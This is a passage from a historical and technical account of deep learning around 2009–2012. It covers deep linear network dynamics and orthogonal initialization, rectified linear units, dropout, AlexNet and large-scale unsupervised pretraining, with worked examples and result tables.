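These experiments showed that good random weights could replace pretraining, but not why the two should be equivalent. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) answered this for networks without nonlinear units. Such a network can compute only what a single layer could, but its layers still have to learn together, and its training shows the long plateaus and sudden improvements seen in ordinary deep networks. Its training dynamics are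 also simple enough to solve exactly.

Saxe and colleagues divided the task into independent associations, each linking one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs. Let $s$ be the strength of an association in the data and $u$ its strength in the network, which is a product of one factor from each layer. With one hidden layer, $u$ grows at a rate proportional to

$$u\,(s-u).$$

Growth is slow while $u$ is close to zero, fast in the middle, and slow again as $u$ approaches $s$. That produces the plateau and the sudden improvement. If each network uses its best learning rate, the number of steps needed to go from $u_0$ to $u_f$ is

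$$t_{\text{shallow}} = c\,\ln\frac{u_f(s-u_0)}{u_0(s-u_f)}, \qquad t_{\infty} = t_{\text{shallow}} + c\left(\frac{s}{u_0}-\frac{s}{u_f}\right),$$

where $t_\infty$ is for an infinitely deep network and $c$ is a constant. Even infinite depth costs only a finite delay, but the delay depends heavily on the starting strength. Take $s = 1$ and stop at $u_f = 0.99$. From $u_0 = 0.001$, the shallow network needs 11.5 units of time and the infinitely deep one about 1,010. From $u_0 = 0.5$, they need 4.6 and 5.6.

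A very deep network therefore learns quickly if every association starts strong and the layers are aligned so that associations do not mix. Layerwise pretraining can produce this starting point, because a linear autoencoder learns to pass on the main directions of variation in its inputs at almost full strength, and a stack of them does so from bottom to top. This helps with the labelled task only if the task depends on the same directions. Saxe and colleagues turned that condition into a test that can be run on a data set before training, and MNIST approximately passes it. For linear networks, the condition is a precise version of the Montreal group's point that unlabelled data helps only when the structure of the inputs is related to the labels.

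Random weights at the scale Glorot and Bengio recommended do not have this property. They preserve a signal's length on average, but each layer stretches some directions and shrinks others. If every layer stretched one direction by a factor of 1.3 and shrank another to 0.56 of its length, the average squared length would stay constant, but after ten layers the first direction would be 14 times as long and the second 0.3% of its original length. The stretched and shrunken directions of random layers do not line up this neatly, but Saxe and colleagues calculated that the product of the layers behaves in the same way, with most directions nearly vanishing and a few growing very large. An error signal in a vanishing direction barely reaches the lower layers.

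Their remedy was to make each layer's starting weights a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects its input without changing any lengths, so a stack of such layers also preserves lengths. They trained linear networks on MNIST with up to 100 layers of units, choosing the best of twenty learning rates at each depth. Learning time grew with depth for scaled random weights but not for greedy pretraining or random orthogonal weights, whose curves were indistinguishable. The gap between scaled and orthogonal weights was modest at a depth of about six, which may be why Glorot and Bengio's simpler rule worked well enough in the networks of the time.

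For nonlinear networks the evidence was weaker. Saxe and colleagues calculated how signals pass through 100 random tanh layers and found that orthogonal weights at the right scale kept a good share of directions from vanishing or exploding. But their theory of learning time does not hold once units leave their linear range. It also does not address pretraining's effect on test error, because all the linear networks eventually reach the same solution. Saxe and colleagues noted that in several studies that used good random weights, pretraining had still sped up training and sometimes improved generalization. They left open whether pretraining would add anything to momentum, dropout or convolutional networks.

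From 2015, three newer techniques replaced earlier ways of keeping gradients at a usable size. He initialization adapts the variance rule to rectified units. Batch normalization rescales the inputs to each unit throughout training. Residual connections give the error signal a direct path around each group of layers.

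## Rectified linear units, 2009 to 2011

Better starting weights and momentum let researchers train deep networks of sigmoid and tanh units without pretraining. Over the same years, groups in New York, Toronto and Montreal found that changing the unit itself removed much of the difficulty. A rectified linear unit outputs its total input $s$ if that is positive and zero otherwise:

$$f(s) = \max(0, s).$$

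The slope of a rectified linear unit is 1 for any positive input and 0 for any negative one. At zero the slope is undefined, and programs usually treat it as 0.

### One pass forward and back

Suppose a network has one unit in each of three layers, no biases, an input of 1, and weights of 2, 0.5 and 1.5 from the bottom up. With rectified linear units, the outputs are 2 × 1 = 2, 0.5 × 2 = 1 and 1.5 × 1 = 1.5.

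If an error signal of 1 arrives at the top unit, only the weights change it on its way down, because all three slopes are 1. The signal becomes 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 at the middle unit and 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 at the bottom unit. The table compares these values with those for sigmoid units that have the same weights.

| Layer | Rectified: output | Slope | Error signal | Sigmoid: output | Slope | Error signal |
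|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (top) | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.714 | 0.204 | 0.204 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.608 | 0.238 | 0.073 |
| 1 (bottom) | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 0.004 |

The signal at the bottom layer is about 200 times weaker with sigmoid units than with rectified units, entirely because of the sigmoid units' slopes. With rectified units, the signal can still vanish or explode if the weights are badly scaled.

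If the middle layer gains a second unit, with a weight of −1 from the bottom unit, the new unit's input is −2, so its output and slope are both 0. It adds nothing to the layer above and passes no error signal down, so the rest of the network behaves as before. If all the units were sigmoids, the new unit would output 0.293 and affect everything above it.

### Sparse activity

Activity is sparse when only a minority of units have a nonzero output for any one input. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) noted in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* that about half of the rectified units in a network with random weights output exactly zero, and that a penalty on the size of the outputs raises that proportion. For a given set of active units, the network is linear, so the rectifiers do not weaken the error signal as it passes back along the active paths. The network is nonlinear overall because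 different inputs activate different sets of units.

Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) gave several reasons why sparse activity might be useful. A small change in the input leaves most of the same units active, and a complicated input can use more units than a simple one. Sparse activity is also closer to biology, since an estimated 1% to 4% of the brain's neurons are active at any moment.

To test the effect of sparsity, Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) trained 200 rectifier networks on MNIST with penalties of different strengths on the hidden units' activations. Test error was about the same when anywhere from 70% to 85% of the activations were zero, and rose beyond that. The experiment shows that a large share of zeros does not hurt accuracy, but it does not show that sparsity was the reason rectifier networks did well.

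Units that are off weaken the error signal somewhat. Glorot and Bengio's rule for starting weights assumes a slope of 1 everywhere, so with half the units off, the variance of the signal halves at each layer. After four layers of equal width, the signal's standard deviation is a quarter of its original value, compared with 1/2,304 for sigmoid units with the old range. He initialization later corrected for this by doubling the variance of the weights.

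### What the unit costs

A rectified unit can stop responding altogether. Suppose the weighted sum of a unit's inputs never exceeds 6 on any training image, and one large update pushes its bias to −10. Its total input is then negative for every image, so its slope is always 0. No error signal reaches its weights, and it stays off unless changes in the layers below raise its input. *Rectifier Nonlinearities Improve Neural Network Acoustic Models* (Maas, Hannun and Ng, 2013) tested a variant with a small slope for negative inputs, which lets such a unit recover.

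A rectified unit's output also has no upper limit, which can cause numerical problems, and Glorot and colleagues penalized the outputs partly to prevent this. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the network's output. But it divides the gradient for the incoming weights by 10 and multiplies the gradient for the outgoing weights by 10, so a single learning rate doesn't suit both.

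A rectified unit discards the size of a negative input, so a network may need twice as many units to treat positive and negative values alike. Fleuret's lecture slides *Rectifiers* describe a 2016 variant that keeps both $\max(0, s)$ and $\max(0, -s)$, which doubles the number of outputs.

### Random filters on Caltech-101

The first sign that the nonlinearity mattered so much came from convolutional networks. *What Is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?* (Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2009) used Caltech-101, a set of photographs of objects in 101 categories, with only 30 training images per category. The networks had two stages of filters, and each stage averaged the filter outputs over small neighbourhoods.

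They varied two optional steps between filtering and averaging. Rectification replaced each filter output with its absolute value. Normalization subtracted the local average from each value and divided the result by the local spread. They also varied how they set the filters, and in some networks they left the filters random and trained only the classifier. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network recognized, averaged over categories.

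| Filters | Rectification and normalization | Rectification only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, then fine-tuned | 65.5% | 60.5% | 32.0% |
| Random start, trained with labels | 64.7% | 59.5% | 29.7% |
| Pretrained, then fixed | 63.7% | 46.7% | 9.1% |
| Random and fixed | 62.9% | 33.7% | 8.8% |

When both steps were included, a network with untrained filters came within 3 percentage points of the fully trained one. Without them, a network that was pretrained and fine-tuned reached only 32.0%. Adding the two steps also more than doubled the accuracy of a network trained only with labels, without removing any filters. This was evidence against researchers' earlier explanation that supervised convolutional networks did poorly on this data set because they had too many weights for so few images.

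Pretraining helped more when the architecture was weaker. With fixed filters, pretraining added 13 points when the network had rectification alone, but less than 1 point when the network also had normalization.

Gradients cannot explain the result for fixed random filters, because no error signal passes through them. Jarrett and colleagues thought that averaging lets positive and negative responses from neighbouring positions cancel, and that rectification prevents this. Taking the largest value in each neighbourhood instead of the average also helped, as this explanation predicts. They rectified by taking the absolute value, but reported similar results with the positive part, which is what a rectified linear unit computes.

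Random filters worked well only when labels were scarce. On a version of NORB with 4,860 training images per class, learned filters were much better than random ones. Rectification and normalization still helped, but they only cut the error from 6.9% to 5.6%.

The New York group returned to the question in Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2016), *What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?*, which they wrote in November 2011 and posted years later. A randomly initialized network trained only with labels, plus a penalty that kept its outputs sparse, recognized 69.0% of the Caltech-101 images. The same architecture with unsupervised pretraining and without the penalty reached 66.2%. Their best result, 70.6%, came from a more complex network whose pretraining also used the labels. Pretraining had a larger advantage on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was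 73.1% without it, 74.7% with unsupervised pretraining, and 77.6% with the best pretraining that used labels.

### Rectified units inside RBMs

The Toronto group introduced rectified linear units as an improvement to layerwise pretraining. A binary hidden unit is either on or off, so its state cannot show how strongly a feature is present. Nair and Hinton (2010), in *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, replaced each binary unit with infinitely many copies that share its weights but have biases lower by 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on. The expected number of copies that are on is

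$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \sigma(s - i + 0.5) \approx \log(1 + e^s).$$

For $s = 3$, both sides are about 3.05. The function on the right, softplus, is a smooth version of the rectifier. The copies are ordinary binary units, so the RBM's learning rule stays the same. Sampling them all would be slow, so Nair and Hinton used $\max(0, s + \text{noise})$ instead, with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma(s)$. For fine-tuning by backpropagation they dropped the noise, which leaves the rectified linear unit $\max(0, s)$.

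With zero biases, doubling an image's brightness doubles the output of every active unit and leaves the others at zero, so the network preserves relative brightness through many layers. Nair and Hinton expected this to help with images taken under different lighting.

They tested the units on a harder version of NORB, in which toys appear at different positions and sizes on cluttered backgrounds. They trained on 233,280 images, each a stereo pair reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. The table gives the test error for networks with hidden layers of 4,000 and 2,000 units.

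| Layers pretrained as RBMs | Rectified units | Binary units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 23.6% |
| First only | 16.5% | 18.8% |
| Both | 15.2% | 18.8% |

Rectified units without pretraining had lower error than binary units with pretraining. Pretraining still lowered the rectified network's error by 2.4 percentage points, about half as much as it lowered the binary network's. The 58,320 test images show only five toys from each of five classes, so they are not independent, and differences of this size are less reliable than they would be with that many independent images. On a second task, judging whether two photographs show the same person, rectified units also scored higher, but the differences were too small for firm conclusions.

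### Four image sets, with and without pretraining

Glorot and colleagues then asked whether rectified networks needed pretraining. They compared rectified, tanh and softplus units on four image sets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, the cluttered NORB images, and NISTP, which contains randomly distorted handwritten characters in 62 classes.

The networks had three hidden layers of 1,000 units, except on NORB, where they used Nair and Hinton's layer sizes. Half of the networks started from random weights, and the other half started as stacks of denoising autoencoders that had learned to restore images with a quarter of the pixels blanked.

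If a rectified unit in an autoencoder's output layer gives zero for a pixel that should be bright, its slope is also zero, so the error does not change the unit's weights. Glorot and colleagues therefore used softplus units to reconstruct the images and kept rectified units for the code.

The table gives test error, with the data sets in order of size.

| Data set | Training images | Rectified, random start | Rectified, pretrained | Tanh, random start | Tanh, pretrained | Softplus, random start | Softplus, pretrained |
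|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50,000 | 1.43% | 1.20% | 1.57% | 1.16% | 1.77% | 1.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50.86% | 49.96% | 52.62% | 50.79% | 53.20% | 49.52% |
| NORB | 233,172 | 16.40% | 16.46% | 19.29% | 17.66% | 17.68% | 19.19% |
| NISTP | 81.9 million | 32.64% | 32.86% | 36.46% | 35.89% | 35.48% | 33.27% |

With rectified units, pretraining no longer helped on the two large sets, where the pretrained networks did very slightly worse. They still did slightly better on the other two. On MNIST they made 23 fewer errors, a difference of about 1.4 standard errors if the two networks' mistakes are independent. On CIFAR-10 their error rate was 0.9 points lower, about 0.9 standard errors. The regularization explanation predicts that the advantage of pretraining shrinks as labelled data grow, as it did here.

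Pretraining improved tanh networks on every dataset, although the gain on NISTP was only about 1.2 standard errors. On NORB, pretraining cut the tanh network's error by 1.6 percentage points, while switching to rectified units without pretraining cut it by 2.9. Pretraining the rectified network gave no further improvement. Much of pretraining's benefit on NORB came from compensating for a poor choice of unit.

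Glorot and colleagues tested softplus units because the rectifier's flat half might block the error signal, which a smooth curve never blocks completely. Surprisingly, softplus networks trained from random weights did worse than rectifier networks on all four datasets. On NORB, the group also tried a family of curves between the two, and the error fell steadily from 17.68% to 16.40% as the curve approached the rectifier. They suggested that outputs of exactly zero do no harm as long as some units in each layer are active, and may even help by concentrating the error signal on those units.

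The NORB result conflicts with that of Nair and Hinton, whose RBM-pretrained rectified network had an error of 15.2%, lower than any in the table. Glorot and colleagues considered the findings compatible because they had used a different kind of pretraining. The table shows only that pretraining with denoising autoencoders did not help rectified networks on NORB, so a better unsupervised method might still have helped.

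All these networks were also fully connected, and their error rates on CIFAR-10, about 50%, were more than twice the rate of the Swiss group's best convolutional network.

Speech researchers soon found a similar pattern. László Tóth trained rectified networks on TIMIT without pretraining and got a phone error rate of 20.8% with simple phone states, almost the same as the 20.7% for pretrained sigmoid networks. With triphone states the error rate was 19.8%. On Switchboard, Maas and colleagues found that rectified networks without pretraining had a word error rate about 2 percentage points lower than sigmoid networks. *On Rectified Linear Units For Speech Processing* reports that very deep rectified networks trained successfully from random weights on a large-vocabulary task. The 2012 image classifier AlexNet also used rectified units.

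### Restaurant reviews with few labels

In the main image experiments, every training image had a label. Glorot and colleagues also pretrained networks on all the NORB images but fine-tuned them on only a fraction of the labels. Pretraining helped rectified networks a great deal when labels were few, but the benefit shrank as the number of labels grew and disappeared when every image had one. Tanh networks benefited however many labels they had.

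They then turned to a task where labels really were scarce: predicting the ratings of restaurant reviews on the website OpenTable, from one to five stars. There were 10,000 labelled reviews for training, 10,000 for testing, and 300,000 without labels. The input recorded only which of the 5,000 most common words appeared in a review, so on average 99.4% of the input values were zero. Pretraining used both the labelled and unlabelled reviews. The table gives the root mean squared error in stars.

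| Network | Pretraining | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer | No | 0.885 |
| Three layers, rectified | No | 0.833 at best |
| One layer, rectified | Yes | 0.807 |
| Three layers, tanh | Yes | 0.774 |
| Three layers, rectified | Yes | 0.746 |

Pretraining lowered the error of the three-layer rectified network by at least 0.087, about three times the advantage of rectified units over tanh units. Without pretraining, the three-layer network did worse than a network with a single pretrained layer.

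Unlabelled reviews help the network learn about rare words. A word that occurs in one review in 2,000 appears in only about five of the labelled reviews, too few to learn what it implies about the rating. It appears in about 155 of the labelled and unlabelled reviews combined, enough for an autoencoder to learn which more common words accompany it. What the network learns about the common words from labelled reviews then also applies in part to the rare one.

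The three-layer rectified network correctly classified 78.95% of a standard set of Amazon product reviews as positive or negative. The best earlier method, which used deep belief nets with binary units, reached 73.72%.

Pretraining therefore had two separate benefits. It made saturating units easier to train, and rectified units largely removed the need for that. It also let a network learn from unlabeled examples, such as those 300,000 reviews, and changing the type of unit could not replace that benefit.

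## Dropout and AlexNet, 2012

Rectified units and better starting weights did little to prevent overfitting, so on small labelled sets such as MNIST, pretrained networks still made fewer errors than networks trained from random weights. In 2012 Hinton's group in Toronto published dropout, a regularizer that closed most of this gap. The same year the group used it in AlexNet, an image classifier trained from random weights, which won the ImageNet competition with an error rate about ten percentage points below the runner-up's.

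### Switching units off at random

Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) introduced the method in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*. For every training image, the program takes three steps:

1. It switches off each hidden unit with a probability of 0.5, and often also blanks a random 20% of the pixels.
2. It runs the forward pass and backpropagation through the remaining units. The weights to and from the missing units get no gradient from this image.
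3. It switches all the units back on and makes a new random choice for the next image.

On test images the network uses all its units. About twice as many are then on as during training, so the program halves every weight that leaves a hidden unit. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, a longer study of the method, gave the rule for any probability $p$ of keeping a unit:

$$\text{training: } s_i = b_i + \sum_j w_{ij}\,r_j\,y_j, \qquad \text{testing: } s_i = b_i + \sum_j p\,w_{ij}\,y_j.$$

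Here $y_j$ is the output of unit $j$ in the layer below, and $r_j$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The total input $s_i$ in training, averaged over the random values of $r_j$, equals the total input in testing.

Dropout damages the hidden layers much as denoising autoencoders damage their inputs, but does so while the network learns from labels.

### An example with two hidden units

Suppose two hidden units feed one sigmoid output unit, which gives the probability that an image shows a 7. For one training image of a 7, the hidden units output 3 and 0.5. Their weights to the output unit are 1 and −2, and there is no bias. Dropout produces one of four thinned networks, each a quarter of the time.

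| Hidden units left on | Total input to the output unit | Probability of a 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 0.881 |
| First only | 3 | 0.953 |
| Second only | −1 | 0.269 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.500 |

The second unit pushes the output the wrong way. With both units on, the error signal is 1 − 0.881 = 0.119, so a learning rate of 0.1 changes the second unit's weight by 0.1 × 0.119 × 0.5 = 0.006. With the first unit off, the error signal is 0.731 and the weight changes by 0.037, six times as much. In ordinary training, the first unit's large contribution keeps the error signal small, so the second unit's mistake persists.

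Hinton and colleagues used the term co-adaptation for units' dependence on particular other units. Units that work only in particular combinations can fit the training images very well, but the combinations often fail on new images. Srivastava and colleagues compared them to conspiracies, where ten plots of five people each are more likely to cause havoc than one plot that needs fifty people to play their parts correctly. They also trained two autoencoders on MNIST, each with 256 rectified units, one with dropout and one without. The two had similar reconstruction errors, but only the dropout network had units that individually detected edges, strokes and spots.

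### Averaging many networks

A network with $n$ hidden units contains $2^n$ thinned networks, all sharing one set of weights. Averaging the predictions of several different networks usually lowers test error, and halving the weights is a way to average all the thinned networks with little computation.

In the example, halving the weights gives a total input of 0.5 × 3 − 1 × 0.5 = 1 and a probability of 0.731. The geometric mean of the four probabilities in the table is 0.580 for a 7, and the same calculation gives 0.213 for any other digit. Scaling these two figures to add up to 1 turns 0.580 into 0.731, exactly the result from halving. Hinton and colleagues noted that halving the weights and taking the scaled geometric mean always give the same result when there is a single hidden layer. The arithmetic mean of the four probabilities is 0.651, which differs from the result from halving.

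In deeper networks, halving the weights only approximates the geometric mean of the thinned networks' predictions. Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues (2013), in *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks*, tested this approximation on rectifier networks with 20 hidden units, few enough to run all $2^{20}$ thinned versions, about a million, on every test example. On seven two-class tasks, they found no significant difference in test error between the exact geometric mean and the halved weights.

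Averaging does not explain all of dropout's benefit, though. Warde-Farley and colleagues also trained 360 networks separately on MNIST, each with its own fixed random half of the units. Together these networks had a test error of 1.66%, compared with 1.06% for a single network trained with dropout. The researchers had tuned the settings for dropout, which put the separate networks at a disadvantage, but the gap of 60 test images suggests that much of the regularization comes from sharing weights. Random noise alone does not explain the benefit either. A variant that dropped units in the same random way, but adjusted one thinned network at each step to improve the joint prediction of all of them, generalized no better than ordinary training.

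In linear regression, Srivastava and colleagues could work out the effect exactly. Dropping inputs at random amounts, on average, to minimizing

$$\|y - Xw\|^2 + \frac{1-p}{p}\,\|\Gamma w\|^2,$$

where $X$ holds the training inputs, $y$ the targets, and $\Gamma$ is a diagonal matrix that gives inputs with larger values a larger penalty. The factor in front of the penalty is 1 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.25 when $p$ is 0.8. Dropout thus has a single setting for its strength, like a weight penalty.

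### MNIST with and without pretraining

The Toronto group tested dropout on the permutation-invariant version of MNIST, both in training networks from random weights and in fine-tuning pretrained ones. The pretrained networks included the deep belief net with layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units and a deep Boltzmann machine, a similar stack in which all the connections run both ways. The table gives test errors from Srivastava and colleagues.

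| Network | Ordinary training | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid units, random start | 1.60% | 1.35% |
| Rectified units, random start, three layers of 1,024 | – | 1.25% |
| Same, with a limit on the weights | – | 1.06% |
| Same, two layers of 8,192 | – | 0.95% |
| Deep belief net, pretrained | 1.18% | 0.92% |
| Deep Boltzmann machine, pretrained | 0.96% | 0.79% |

The limit applies to the weights coming into each hidden unit. If an update pushes the sum of their squares above the limit, the program scales them down. Training can then start with a very high learning rate without the weights growing out of control.

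The 1.60% baseline is an old figure from Simard and colleagues. Hinton and colleagues called it the best published result for a plain network, but Glorot and colleagues had reported 1.43% for rectified units in 2011, and Hinton's own 2006 table had included a network at 1.51%.

With sigmoid units, pretraining a deep belief net reduced errors by 42 without dropout and 43 with it. Dropout therefore did not appear to reduce the benefit of pretraining, although the networks compared differ in size. Rectified units with limited weights narrowed the gap. The best unpretrained network in the table made only three more errors than the pretrained deep belief net, but it used about 74 million weights to the deep belief net's 1.7 million. It made 16 more errors than the deep Boltzmann machine, a difference of about 1.2 standard errors if the mistakes are independent. The table includes no pretrained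 network of rectified units, so it does not show whether pretraining would have improved the best unpretrained network.

Another experiment compared regularizers on a network with three hidden layers, rectified units and random starting weights. Its test error was 1.62% with a penalty on the squares of the weights, 1.35% with the limit alone, 1.25% with dropout and the penalty, and 1.05% with dropout and the limit. The drop from 1.62% to 1.05% is 57 test images, or about 3.5 standard errors. In the Montreal experiments, pretraining had removed about 40 errors, and weight penalties had removed far fewer. Dropout was the first general-purpose regularizer to match pretraining on this task, and it needed no separate training stage.

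To combine pretraining with dropout, Srivastava and colleagues doubled the pretrained weights before fine-tuning, because pretraining keeps all the units on and dropout then turns half of them off. They had worried that randomly turning units off would erase what pretraining had learned. This happened at the learning rates that suited random starting weights, but not at lower ones.

Pretraining kept a clearer advantage on speech. On TIMIT, a six-layer network trained with dropout from random weights had a phone error rate of 21.8%, while pretrained four-layer and eight-layer networks fine-tuned with dropout both reached 19.7%. Without dropout, the pretrained four-layer network had an error rate of 22.7%, so combining the two methods worked better than either alone.

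Dropout also cannot make up for a shortage of labeled data. When Srivastava and colleagues trained on only 100 or 500 MNIST digits, it gave no improvement, because the network could memorize so few examples despite the noise. The benefit grew with more data, then shrank as overfitting became less of a problem. On 200,000 newswire articles, dropout lowered the error only from 31.05% to 29.62%. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that dropout makes language models worse when they see each piece of text only once. Dropout also made training take two to three times as long.

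### AlexNet

ImageNet is a collection of more than 15 million labelled photographs in about 22,000 categories. From 2010 its organizers ran an annual contest on 1,000 of the categories, with about 1.2 million training images and 150,000 test images. The main score was the top-5 error, the percentage of test images whose correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. The top-1 error counts only the first guess.

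Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described the Toronto group's 2012 entry in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The network, which became known as AlexNet after Alex Krizhevsky, has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The table gives the number of weights, calculated from the filter and layer sizes.

| Layer | Contents | Weights |
|---|---|---|
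| 1 | 96 filters, 11 × 11 pixels | 35,000 |
| 2 | 256 filters, 5 × 5 | 307,000 |
| 3 | 384 filters, 3 × 3 | 885,000 |
| 4 | 384 filters, 3 × 3 | 664,000 |
| 5 | 256 filters, 3 × 3 | 442,000 |
| 6 | 4,096 units, fully connected | 37.7 million |
| 7 | 4,096 units, fully connected | 16.8 million |
| 8 | 1,000 outputs, one per category | 4.1 million |

After the first, second and fifth layers, the network keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood of a filter's outputs. All the hidden units are rectified. On CIFAR-10, a smaller network with rectified units reached a training error of 25% six times as fast as one with tanh units. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks using saturating units such as tanh.

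About 96% of AlexNet's 61 million weights are in its fully connected layers. A label that picks one of 1,000 categories carries about 10 bits, so the whole training set supplies about 12 million bits of labels, or 0.2 bits per weight. The 2006 deep belief net had 0.12 bits per weight. By Hinton's earlier argument, AlexNet was almost as short of label information as the deep belief net, which had needed a generative model to learn its features.

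To reduce overfitting, Krizhevsky and colleagues applied dropout to the sixth and seventh layers and enlarged the training set with altered images. The program cut a random patch of 224 by 224 pixels from each 256 by 256 photograph and mirrored half of the patches, which allowed about 2,000 versions of each image. It also shifted the colours at random to imitate changes in lighting. Removing either the patches or dropout caused substantial overfitting.

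AlexNet's starting weights were random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.01 in every layer. Glorot and Bengio's rule would have given 0.012 and 0.016 for the two largest layers, so 0.01 was close to the right scale there. Many of the biases started at 1, which gave the rectified units positive inputs from the beginning.

AlexNet was too large for a graphics card with 3 gigabytes of memory, so two cards each held half the filters and exchanged results only at certain layers. Training took about 90 passes through the images over five to six days.

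### What each part contributed

On the 2010 contest images, whose test labels were public, AlexNet had a top-1 error of 37.5% and a top-5 error of 17.0%. The best previously published results were 45.7% and 25.7%. Krizhevsky and colleagues measured how much several parts of the system contributed. The dropout row comes from Hinton and colleagues, who had tested a somewhat less accurate network on ImageNet a few months earlier.

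| Feature | Drop in top-1 error (points) | Drop in top-5 error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout in one layer, earlier network | 6.2 | – |
| Each middle convolutional layer | about 2 | – |
| Two cards, with twice as many filters in most layers | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Averaging predictions over ten patches of a test image | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Scaling down a filter's output where neighbouring filters respond strongly | 1.4 | 1.2 |
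| Random colour shifts | over 1 | – |
| Overlapping neighbourhoods when taking the largest value | 0.4 | 0.3 |

In the earlier network, dropout lowered the top-1 error from 48.6% to 42.4%, a much larger gain than any other in the table. Without it, the network would have been behind the best older method. The group measured each effect separately, so the combined effect may differ from their sum.

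Depth mattered too. Each of the middle convolutional layers held no more than about 1.5% of the weights, yet removing any one of them lowered accuracy by about two points.

### The 2012 contest

In ImageNet's official results, the Toronto team's entry that used only the supplied images had a top-5 error of 16.4%, and its entry that also learned from extra ImageNet images had 15.3%. The runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2%, and the next two teams had 27.0% and 27.1%. These three teams fed hand-designed descriptions of image patches into linear classifiers.

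AlexNet's well-known error rate of 15.3% slightly overstates how well it did without pretraining. That figure comes from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which were first trained to classify all 15 million ImageNet photographs into 22,000 categories. This supervised pretraining lowered a single network's error from 18.2% to 16.6%. The other five networks started from random weights and together had an error of 16.4%, which is a fairer figure to compare with the runner-up's and is still 37% lower.

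Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet without unsupervised pretraining and reported no experiment testing whether it would have helped. They wrote that they had left it out to simplify their experiments, "even though we expect that it will help", especially if more computing power allowed much larger networks without a matching increase in labelled data.

In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote that many researchers had wrongly concluded that deep networks could not learn from random weights, when the networks had needed far more labelled data and computing power. Sutskever and others had blamed poor starting weights for networks failing to fit their training data. The two explanations are compatible, because a shortage of labels accounts for a different problem, in which a large classifier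 fits its training images but does badly on new ones.

### A billion weights and ten million video frames

The largest unsupervised network of the same year came from Google and Stanford. Le, Ranzato and colleagues trained an autoencoder with about a billion weights on 10 million frames from YouTube videos (*Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, 2011, presented at a conference in 2012). Training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total.

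The network had three stages, each with a layer of filters, a layer of pooling units that combined neighbouring filter outputs, and a layer that normalized the results. Each stage minimized

$$\sum_x \Big( \|W_2 W_1^{\top}x - x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j \sqrt{\epsilon + H_j (W_1^{\top}x)^2}\, \Big),$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the encoding and decoding weights, $H_j$ holds the fixed weights of pooling unit $j$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The first term rewards a good reconstruction of the input. The second is the total activity of the pooling units, so it favours codes in which few of them respond. Le and colleagues trained the three stages at the same time by adding up their objectives. The method was therefore no longer greedy in the strict sense, but every stage still had its own unsupervised goal.

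After training, one unit responded mainly to faces, although no frame had a label. It was 81.7% accurate as a face detector on 37,000 test images. Always answering "no face" would have scored 64.8%, and the best of 100,000 random image patches, used as a template, scored 74%. When Le and colleagues retrained without the frames in which a standard program had found a face, the best unit scored only 72.5%. Other units responded to cat faces and human bodies.

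They then added a classifier and fine-tuned the whole network on ImageNet labels. On the full set of 22,000 categories, it classified 15.8% of the images correctly, compared with 13.6% for the same network trained from random weights and 9.3% for the best earlier method. Its 84.2% error rate can't be compared directly with the 15.3% of AlexNet's entry, because Le and colleagues counted only the first guess and had 22 times as many categories to choose from, many of them hard to tell apart.

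Krizhevsky and colleagues also reported a test much more similar to one of Le's. Both groups used an older release of ImageNet with about 9 million images in about 10,000 categories, training on a random half and testing on the other. Their splits differed, but both groups thought this hardly affected the results.

| Network | Categories | Guesses allowed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues, random start | 22,000 | 1 | 86.4% |
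| Le and colleagues, pretrained | 22,000 | 1 | 84.2% |
| Le and colleagues, random start | 10,000 | 1 | 83.9% |
| Le and colleagues, pretrained | 10,000 | 1 | 80.8% |
| AlexNet with a sixth convolutional layer | 10,000 | 1 | 67.4% |
| AlexNet with a sixth convolutional layer | 10,000 | 5 | 40.9% |
| AlexNet, one network | 1,000 | 1 | 40.7% |
| AlexNet, one network | 1,000 | 5 | 18.2% |

On 10,000 categories, AlexNet's first guess was right 32.6% of the time, compared with 19.2% for Le's pretrained network, which had about 16 times as many weights. The networks differed in almost everything besides pretraining, so this does not show that pretraining was useless. Le's filters did not share weights across the image, so the network had to learn the same edge detector again at every position, and the work came before dropout. Pretraining improved Le's own results by two to three percentage points,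 but the 13-point gap to AlexNet shows that architecture and supervised training methods had become much more important for this task than pretraining on unlabelled images.

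## Unlabelled data after 2012: image classifiers and language models

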